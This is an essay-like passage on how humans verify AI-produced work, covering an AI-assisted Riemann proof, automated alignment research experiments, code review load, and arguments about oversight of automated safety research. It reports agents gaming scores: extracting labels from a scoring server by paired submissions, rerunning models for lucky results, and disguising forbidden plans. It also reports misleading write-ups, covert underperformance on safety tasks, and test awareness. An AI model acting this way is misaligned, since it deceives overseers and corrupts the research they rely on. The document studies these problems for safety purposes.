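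De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should not accept a proof merely because a machine can check it. They think a proof must be something people can understand and share. They point out that for most of history, a person had to grasp a theorem's key ideas to prove it, and could then explain them to others. Proof also gave mathematicians independence. In practice they often trusted colleagues, but in principle anyone with the training could work through a proof and see for themselves that the theorem was true. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, made a similar complaint to Quanta Magazine on the day of the release, saying that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the Lean proof "doesn't answer it at all".

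Others value knowing that the result is true and expect the explanation to follow. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, calls the proof perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics and compares it to AlphaGo's 37th move. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available, but he agrees that mathematicians will not be satisfied with 17 million lines of code and thinks distilling the ideas will take years. In their certification, the Lean and Mathlib communities also looked forward to the work of explaining the proof's new ideas.

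The two sides agree on more than the word "empty" suggests. Hardly anyone on either side thinks that the theorem is false or that an explanation would be worthless. They disagree about how much mathematicians gained on 20 November and how confidently they can expect an explanation to follow.

De Toffoli and Duede are right that the proof changed what mathematicians have to take on trust. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks independently, but will learn only that the proof passes them. Mathematicians have been in a similar position before with the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. It fills more than 10,000 journal pages, and mathematicians use it even though very few people have ever understood all of it. But someone understood each part when it was written, which is not true of the Riemann proof.

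The proof is still useful, because mathematicians can apply a theorem without knowing why it holds. Many had already proved results of the form "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and they can now drop the "if" wherever the version Alpöge proved is strong enough. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but could guarantee its speed and accuracy together only by assuming the hypothesis. That guarantee no longer depends on an assumption, though this matters less than it would have in 1976, since other mathematicians found a fast test in 2002 that never needed the hypothesis. Mathematicians can also study a confirmed proof without the risk of spending years explaining an argument that turns out to be wrong.

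It is harder to say whether an explanation will follow. The four-colour theorem gives reason for doubt, because mathematicians kept simplifying its proof for decades and still had to check hundreds of cases by computer. The Riemann proof looks more promising because it shrank by more than 99% in five days and appears to depend on ideas that connect with established theories, whereas the four-colour proof consisted largely of separate cases.

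The decimal for 1/7 repeats after six digits, the longest cycle possible for 7. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that infinitely many primes have the longest possible cycle, but he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions than the ones in Alpöge's theorem. Alpöge expects that the method will extend to a wider family with more time. The checkers cannot settle whether he is right, because they can only test proofs that have already been written. A mathematician who understood why the first proof works would have a much better idea of how far the method can go.

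## Automated alignment research: what the first experiments produced and what people could check

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of Lean that can certify that a training method has made an AI system honest, and they often disagree about what would count as success. AI agents have made the most progress on a few alignment problems where results can be scored numerically. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some AI research projects, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

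### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to work on a small-scale version of this problem. A weak language model, the teacher, stands in for the human supervisor, and a stronger one, the student, stands in for the more capable AI. The teacher labels training examples, getting many wrong, and the student learns from those labels. The agents had to find a training method that lets the student do much better than its teacher.

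In the main test, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A method that leaves the student at 60% has a PGR of 0, one that brings it to 70% has a PGR of 0.5, and one that brings it to 80% has a PGR of 1.

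Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23, which would be just under 65% in this example. They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs). Each agent had its own workspace, shared findings and code with the others, and could send its student's predictions to a server for scoring. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data, and let it choose its own ideas and experiments. After five more days, in which the agents worked a combined 800 hours, the best method had a PGR of 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

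The comparison is uneven because the two people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for many more hours. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, so their best result was partly due to luck. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

People could still follow what the agents had done. One fairly successful method trains the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them. Another, which Wen and colleagues found more alien, keeps the examples whose labels best fit the student's own way of grouping similar texts. The researchers report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have.

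### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers next tried two of the methods on new tasks, in which the models had to judge whether answers to mathematics problems and pieces of computer code were correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not its design. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human result on coding. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

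Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the guesses the student makes before any training, which are much worse for code than for mathematics. A researcher who knows this can predict other tasks on which the method will fail, but could not do so from the score of 0.75 alone.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, which is within random error. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, so the best method may never have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading out the larger model's preferences was too crude. They also concede that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models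 and data they work with.

### The shortcuts people caught

The weak-to-strong supervision task had a clear test of success, but the agents still found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without using the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also identified which AI model had written each program and which models tended to write correct ones.

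The most direct method was to extract the correct labels from the scoring server. An agent submitted its predictions twice, changing only one answer between submissions. The version that scored higher contained the right answer to that question. The agents did this for the five questions they were least certain about.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries in which agents cheated, but nobody knows how many shortcuts went unnoticed.

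Wen and colleagues took the standard precaution of setting aside harder mathematics and coding problems to test whether a method worked beyond its training data. Some of the shortcuts passed this test too, because the harder problems contained the same patterns. Similarly, repeating a drug assay won't reveal an error if a coloured compound interferes with the assay every time. Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely different datasets, as they did when they moved methods from chat to mathematics.

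Anthropic also warns of an "alien science", in which agents' ideas become much harder to verify or go wrong in ways that people struggle to notice. Wen and colleagues expect this if developers reward agents only for outcomes, and they suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks (standard tests) already measure, and had agents look for training methods that reduce each one.

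For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, described it in writing and submitted its code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the code trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's scores and build on one another's code, but they could not see the test questions.

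The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 20% on a third would score about 50% overall. If it made no progress on the third, it would score zero overall.

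| Failure | Behaviour | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material it processes | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% |
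| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
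| Sycophancy | Giving up the truth to agree with the user | 221 | 26% |

Chen and colleagues give these figures for the main searches. The tests and models differed from one failure to the next, so the figures cannot be used to rank the failures by difficulty.

Using several benchmarks was important. When the team had agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other tests of the same failure, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, a separate check ruled out some methods that had raised their score by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests.

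The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. In all ten cases, the model trained with the highest-scoring method did better on the hidden benchmark than the untrained model. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test and tries to provoke bad behaviour, while another grades the conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

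This is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour beyond the questions the agents were working towards, but weaker evidence that the highest-scoring method was the best. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. On deception, where 10 is the worst grade, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1 respectively. Most of the improvement had come by the middle of the ranking, and further gains in benchmark score brought little or no improvement in the audit.

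The check for side effects was also fairly weak. The team rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, and Anthropic says the accepted fixes did not degrade capabilities. But instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because each fall was within the margin of error for a test of 200 prompts. If training had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Chen and colleagues say the check can rule out a collapse in abilities but cannot show that they are unchanged.

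### Mini-papers and what they let a reader judge

The agents proposed far more methods than people could inspect by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues required a "mini-paper" for each one. It had to explain and justify the idea, cite at least five related works, describe the training procedure and data, and declare any use of outside models or test data. The agent wrote it before training began, and the system then locked the text, so the agent could not invent a justification after seeing the score. A second monitor compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way.

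In one mini-paper on sycophancy, the agent observes that models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects. It proposes asking a model a question, adding an objection such as "Are you sure?", and having the model write two replies, one that keeps the original answer and one that gives in. Training then makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely. The agent predicts that the model will learn to hold its position in general, including on questions it has never seen.

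A specialist reading this can judge whether the idea is plausible, how much of it comes from earlier work, and whether the data seem to copy a benchmark. She might object that a model trained this way could also cling to wrong answers. She also knows what the agent expected, so she can learn more if the experiment fails.

The mini-paper contains no results, so she cannot tell from it whether the method works. Even a high score would not show that the method works for the reason given. Drug researchers had the same difficulty with compounds that killed bacteria but did not act on the intended protein. Unless she reads the code herself, she also has to rely on the monitor to check that it matches the description.

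Finding out why a method works takes further experiments. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search but forbade some techniques. Agents that could only train the model on example answers closed at most 6% of the gap. When they could also train the model to match the probabilities produced by a version of itself, they closed 18.7%, compared with 26.4% when they could use any technique. Matching probabilities therefore accounted for much of the gain, at least for sycophancy in one small model.

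One person would need 13 working weeks just to read the 1,601 mini-papers that Chen and colleagues analysed, at 20 minutes each. The methods have a lot in common, which should make the work easier. On sycophancy, 98% used the same published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. An expert who understands that technique already understands much of what the agents did, and so far there is little sign of an alien science. But the methods grew more complicated during every search.

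Another AI monitor checked the records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for cheating. This review led to 39 confirmed cases among the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had run the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. One agent wrote that its description would emphasize how generic its training examples were. Only one of the 39 methods, a repeated run, reached the top three in its search.

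Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. That is some reason for confidence, but later models may not do the same, and the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating the monitor found. Claude models also did the research, approved the code, looked for cheating, and conducted and graded the Petri audits, so a blind spot they share could have gone undetected at every stage.

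### How the agents compared with human researchers

The team collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

However, the people could not test and improve their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for side effects, and a researcher who saw that result would have tried again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct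 comparison.

Anthropic's headline figures make the agents' advantage over people look larger than it was. On deception, it reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several searches, while the 20% is an average of all the human ideas. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea. The two were also similar, since both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer an ordinary question.

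In a final experiment, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, to avoid all ten failures at once. After about 60 hours they had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. They used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure, but that procedure also has to address problems outside the ten. The agents also tried to improve their Petri scores directly, so Petri was no longer an independent test here.

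### Research questions without a score

Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, on which errors are harder to detect. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to judge agents on open-ended questions. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to a leading AI conference but not yet made them public. They gave each team's question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use and further money for computing. Members of the two teams then reviewed what the agents wrote.

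One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing equipment remotely and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the original authors'. But they dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a handful of signals, none of which worked, and concluded that no working signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

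The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, but they point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

They found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. Their reports were honest but could be hard to use. The reviewer David Africa described the writing as "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of hiding what the agent had done.

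Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. A repeat of one experiment with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. Confirming this kind of work also takes a lot of expert time, because each review took days from someone who had already spent months on the question.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The task was to make AI more capable, and it had a score, but the agents had to come up with a new idea and write it up. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for the extra time its method took. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

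Both agents' write-ups were misleading. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their own notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Because little in the write-ups was directly false, a reader could have discovered the problem only by examining the experiments, and the researchers had to check every result themselves.

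Newer models did better on this test, although they had probably seen the human method in training. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

An agent may also do poor work without disclosing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety research tasks than on matching tasks with another purpose. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. The behaviour was more common where the model had ethical doubts about the task, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem, and the company has not found the exact cause. A person who gets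 a negative result from such an agent cannot easily tell whether the idea was bad or the agent did not try.

### Human review when output doubles

Software companies already have to check large amounts of AI-written work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double each engineer's output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before accepting. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

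The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing even though the shares fell. If these percentages and the growth in output are measured from the same starting point, people commented on about two thirds more changes than before, while the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

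Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden decline, and suggests that much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary. He and colleagues caution that reversals are a coarse measure. They reflect faults that someone notices soon, and can miss security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes.

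Some public software projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes that did. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave contributors more equal weight, so a few very active people may account for it. Among a group the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

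Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written changes in their sample received no review. When changes were reviewed, AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the people involved were often instructing an agent without separately assessing the code. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much people are checking.

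### Looking inside the model

Researchers could try to understand the network itself instead of testing how a model behaves. A full explanation of how a network produces its answers might let people predict what it will do in situations that no benchmark covers. Anthropic's interpretability team had been working toward such an explanation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team would concentrate instead on safety work that can be useful within 18 months.

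A complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in its running systems. Such a monitor might reveal that a model is planning to cheat even if its written reasoning does not mention it, and people can use the warning without understanding the whole network. But someone still has to check that the translation is accurate, since a fluent sentence can misdescribe what the network is doing. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

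## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict for oversight

People have less need to understand a result when they have another way to find out that it is wrong. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof within a day without understanding it, because mathematicians already had a trusted way to check it. Chemists had no such check in place for the A-Lab paper, and *Nature* took more than two years to correct it, although the chemistry was much easier to follow than the mathematics.

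### Five questions about checking

The table compares the six fields by the checks available to the people working in them.

| Field | Is there a cheap check that needs no understanding? | Is the checker independent of the producer? | Do errors show up in use, and how soon? | Can a sample stand for the rest? | What does a late correction cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug screening | Partly. Assays are cheap, but clinical trials are not | Only if the second test works differently | Usually, after months to decades | Rarely. Each compound may act in its own way | Wasted chemistry, or harm to patients |
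| Genome sequencing | No. Confirming a function takes experiments | Often not. Programs copy one another's labels | Seldom, and often only after years | Only among closely related genes | Misdirected research and delayed treatments |
| Survey astronomy | No. A spectrum takes scarce telescope time | Yes. Another telescope takes the spectrum | Seldom, if a filter has discarded the object | Yes for common objects, no for rare ones | Little, unless a rare event has faded |
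| Robot chemistry | Partly. X-ray scans are quick but can be ambiguous | Not in 2023, when one system made and interpreted the powders | Only when someone tries to use the material | Rarely. Each compound needs its own analysis | Wasted work and a misleading record |
| Go and chess | Yes. Every game has a result | Yes. The rules decide | Within hours, except in positions that seldom arise | Yes for ordinary play | A lost game |
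| Formal mathematics | Yes. A program checks every step | Yes. Several groups wrote the checkers | Seldom, but the checker normally finds them first | No, but people can afford to check every proof | Little for the theorem, more if a written account misleads people |

Human understanding kept pace best in games and formal mathematics, where people had agreed on what counts as success before any machine took part. Chemists were still arguing about that after the A-Lab had finished its work.

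An easy check adds little if it misses the same errors as the process that produced the result. Repeating a drug assay can reproduce a false reading, and a gene label does not become more reliable when a second database copies it. Even an independent check tests only what it was designed to test. For example, Lean can confirm a theorem without showing how far the method of its proof will extend.

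A good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. Nobody can cheaply check that a drug is safe, but doctors can count patients' outcomes. Astronomers will not confirm most of Rubin's supernovae, but they can learn about the common types from a sample. Biologists have bad answers to most of the questions, but they can tolerate this largely because a wrong gene label usually does no more than waste research time.

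A result would be most dangerous if it were hard to check, its errors stayed hidden, no sample could represent it, and its failure did great harm. None of the six fields routinely produces such results, though medicine came closest with thalidomide.

Explanations are most useful where other checks are weakest. In the A-Lab dispute, a chemist who knew what structure to expect could learn more from one missing diffraction peak than from an overall score.

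The answers can also change, as they did for the four-colour theorem after years of work on systems for formal proof.

### Evidence from whole fields

Six fields are a small and biased sample. They are well documented partly because something in them went conspicuously well or badly. A field in which people quietly kept up with their machines would attract less comment. Studies of millions of papers avoid this problem, but they can only measure what scientists pay attention to, not what they understand.

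Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to see what happens as a field publishes more. The ranking of a field's 50 most cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in a field with 100,000. Over the same range, the share of new papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it falls from 49% to 13%.

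Chu and Evans think overloaded readers and reviewers stop judging each new idea on its merits and instead place it in relation to papers they already know. If they are right, a large volume of AI-written research could make a field slower to notice new ideas or dangers. However, the cause is uncertain. In the study's *Supplementary Information*, they consider whether a field might instead grow because its members have settled on a productive set of ideas. They could not rule this out, although field size still had an effect after they accounted for the passage of time.

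In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. To compare the range of topics, they represented each paper as a point in an abstract space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, a pattern Hao and colleagues describe as "lonely crowds" around popular topics.

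A difference of under 5% is small. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can hardly have narrowed science as a whole by much. Most of the evidence also comes from older kinds of machine learning, and the study leaves out computer science, where most alignment research takes place. Hao and colleagues admit that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Their most useful finding for this purpose is that the amount of available data strongly affected where scientists used AI, while funding and a topic's earlier prominence made almost no difference.

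AlphaFold's release allows a better test of cause because biologists received hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures almost at once, in July 2021. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. In this case AI drew scientists toward neglected subjects. So far, early-stage drug development has not shifted toward these proteins, and laboratories still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before.

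These findings may be compatible. AI could narrow a field when it works best on data that people already have, and broaden it when it supplies data that was missing.

### The same questions about alignment research

Some alignment research tries to reduce a bad behaviour that a benchmark already measures. Other alignment research has to end in a judgement about whether a new system is safe to release. The five questions have very different answers for these two kinds of research.

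| Question | Reducing a benchmarked failure | Judging whether a new system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a cheap check? | Yes for the score, less so for the behaviour it stands for | No |
| Is the checker independent? | Partly. Agents cannot see the hidden tests, but related models often do the monitoring | Seldom. The researchers, agents and reviewers may share assumptions |
| Do errors show up in use? | Often soon, if users meet the behaviour every day | Perhaps only in a serious failure |
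| Can a sample stand for the rest? | Often, because many of the methods are alike | No. Each new system differs from the last |
| What does a late correction cost? | Usually another round of training | Possibly harm that nobody can reverse |

Benchmarked work is much like drug screening. In both, a score is easy to obtain and can mislead, but researchers can run a different kind of test and try again. For the judgement about a new system, the answer to every question is unfavourable, which is not true of any of the older fields.

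More testing would help less than it does with drugs, because a capable model may recognize a test and behave differently. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's examination of the model Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs of such awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed that activity, bad behaviour increased modestly. Astronomers and chemists don't have this problem, because a supernova or a powder behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it.

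### The case that errors will go unnoticed

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. This alignment research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new agents are to be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

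Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not sabotaging it. They argue that honest work could still make a dangerous system look safe. Their argument has seven premises, some much better supported than others.

The premise about fuzzy tasks is hard to dispute. Researchers cannot put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm to see what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Somebody has to judge how much each substitute reveals about the system's behaviour in use, and how strong the combined evidence is. Bowkis and colleagues think that human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed and that training agents on it would teach them the same flaws.

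They also expect training to select for errors that reviewers miss. If people reward work that looks right and penalize the mistakes they notice, the mistakes that remain will tend to be harder to notice. Drug screening produced a similar effect without training, because each round of testing removed the obvious false hits and left many of the misleading ones.

Some mistakes may be easy to correct but unlike any that a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it, and a reviewer might never think to look for that. KataGo's weakness is good evidence that an unfamiliar mistake need not be a difficult one, because amateurs could exploit it once researchers had found it.

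Errors may also be correlated. Agents that run on the same model share its training and weaknesses, human reviewers share biases, and studies share methods. In gene databases, one mistake can already appear in many entries that look like separate evidence.

The volume of research makes all of this harder to catch. Lermen calculates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. That is roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read if they did nothing else. The comparison overstates the task, since nobody reads every note a human colleague makes. But summaries a thousandth as long would still be ten times as much as those 1,000 people could read, and they would have to trust the summaries. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking after a process has worked well a few times.

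The premise that solutions may rest on arguments people cannot follow is more speculative. The Riemann proof shows that an AI system can help produce a correct argument that nobody can yet explain. However, the alignment methods agents have found so far are mostly variations on published techniques, and the researchers could follow them.

The last premise matters most. Other sciences make serious mistakes and recover. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium called the ether carried light, and physicists later gave it up when experiments and a better theory went against it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may have no safe way to learn from their mistakes, because a developer could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error in how it was assessed.

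If that premise is wrong, the other six describe ordinary scientific problems that people can correct as they go. There is some reason to think it is partly wrong, since developers see minor misbehaviour all the time and learn from it. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, one 2026 model tried to cheat 45% of the time and another falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues cite these figures as evidence of unreliable work, but the figures also show that researchers can catch and count such failures. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models tend to state their intentions, but they doubt that the same techniques will work on systems more capable than people. Nobody has yet been able to test that.

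The two main remedies also have gaps. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that good judgement carries over to tasks they can't, but they could not directly measure whether it had. They could instead divide a hard question into easier ones, for instance by having two AI systems debate a claim before a human judge. Some of the easier questions would still require judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no good method for recombining the answers when their uncertainties are linked.

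### Ten studies that agree

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new system is not scheming and all relying on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows why the shared theory matters.

Suppose the system is unsafe, and each of ten studies has a 20% chance of wrongly reporting that it is safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all ten wrong, the chance is at least 5%, almost 500,000 times higher.

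| Evidence | Chance that every study clears an unsafe system |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | about 1 in 10 million |
| Ten studies with a 5% chance of a common flaw | about 5% |
| Twenty studies with the same 5% chance | about 5% |
| Ten such studies and one that cannot share the flaw | about 1% |

Ten more studies of the same kind barely change the risk, while one study of a different kind cuts it by four fifths, even though that study is no more reliable than the others.

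Checking each study separately would not reveal the problem, because a study that errs about 16% of the time when there is no common flaw still has an overall error rate of 20%, the same as in the independent case. Treating all AI research with suspicion is not enough either. A reader who treated each study as an independent coin toss would expect all ten to be wrong only 0.1% of the time, which is still about 50 times too low.

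The result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure, and nobody knows the real figure for alignment research. Relying on a few key studies could make the links easier to see, but if an agent chose those studies, people would have to trust its choice.

### Reasons for more confidence

One reply is that many tasks do not need the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) make this case in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of their August study. They chose failures with existing benchmarks partly so that they could judge methods by tests fixed in advance rather than by people's opinions.

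The reply is persuasive for this kind of work. Agents did as well when they chose their own starting points as in 30 runs that began from human researchers' ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should refine what the agents find.

Under that division of labour, people still have to decide what to measure, which is a fuzzy task. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also have no test to improve against when a failure is new or rare, and some failures may appear only when a system works for days at a time. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast which failures the next generation of models will have, so that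 researchers can build tests for them in advance.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He classifies research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, a clear score is enough to judge a result. In normal science, researchers have to interpret their experiments, but they can test an interpretation by using it to make new predictions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can only think and argue, and they often fail to agree.

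Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is like normal science, which people have evaluated fairly well. He also takes some comfort that other fields need to evaluate AI's work too. A company that wants AI to cure cancer or plan its business has to know whether the AI's work is any good. So many people will have strong reasons to improve evaluation, and alignment researchers could borrow their methods.

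Carlsmith acknowledges that this reassurance has limits. A mistake in another field may do less damage, and AI may transform the other sciences only after its own development has sped up, leaving too little time for alignment. Some alignment research is also conceptual, including part of any final judgement about safety. He hopes that AI agents can first do a large amount of experimental work, including work on better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

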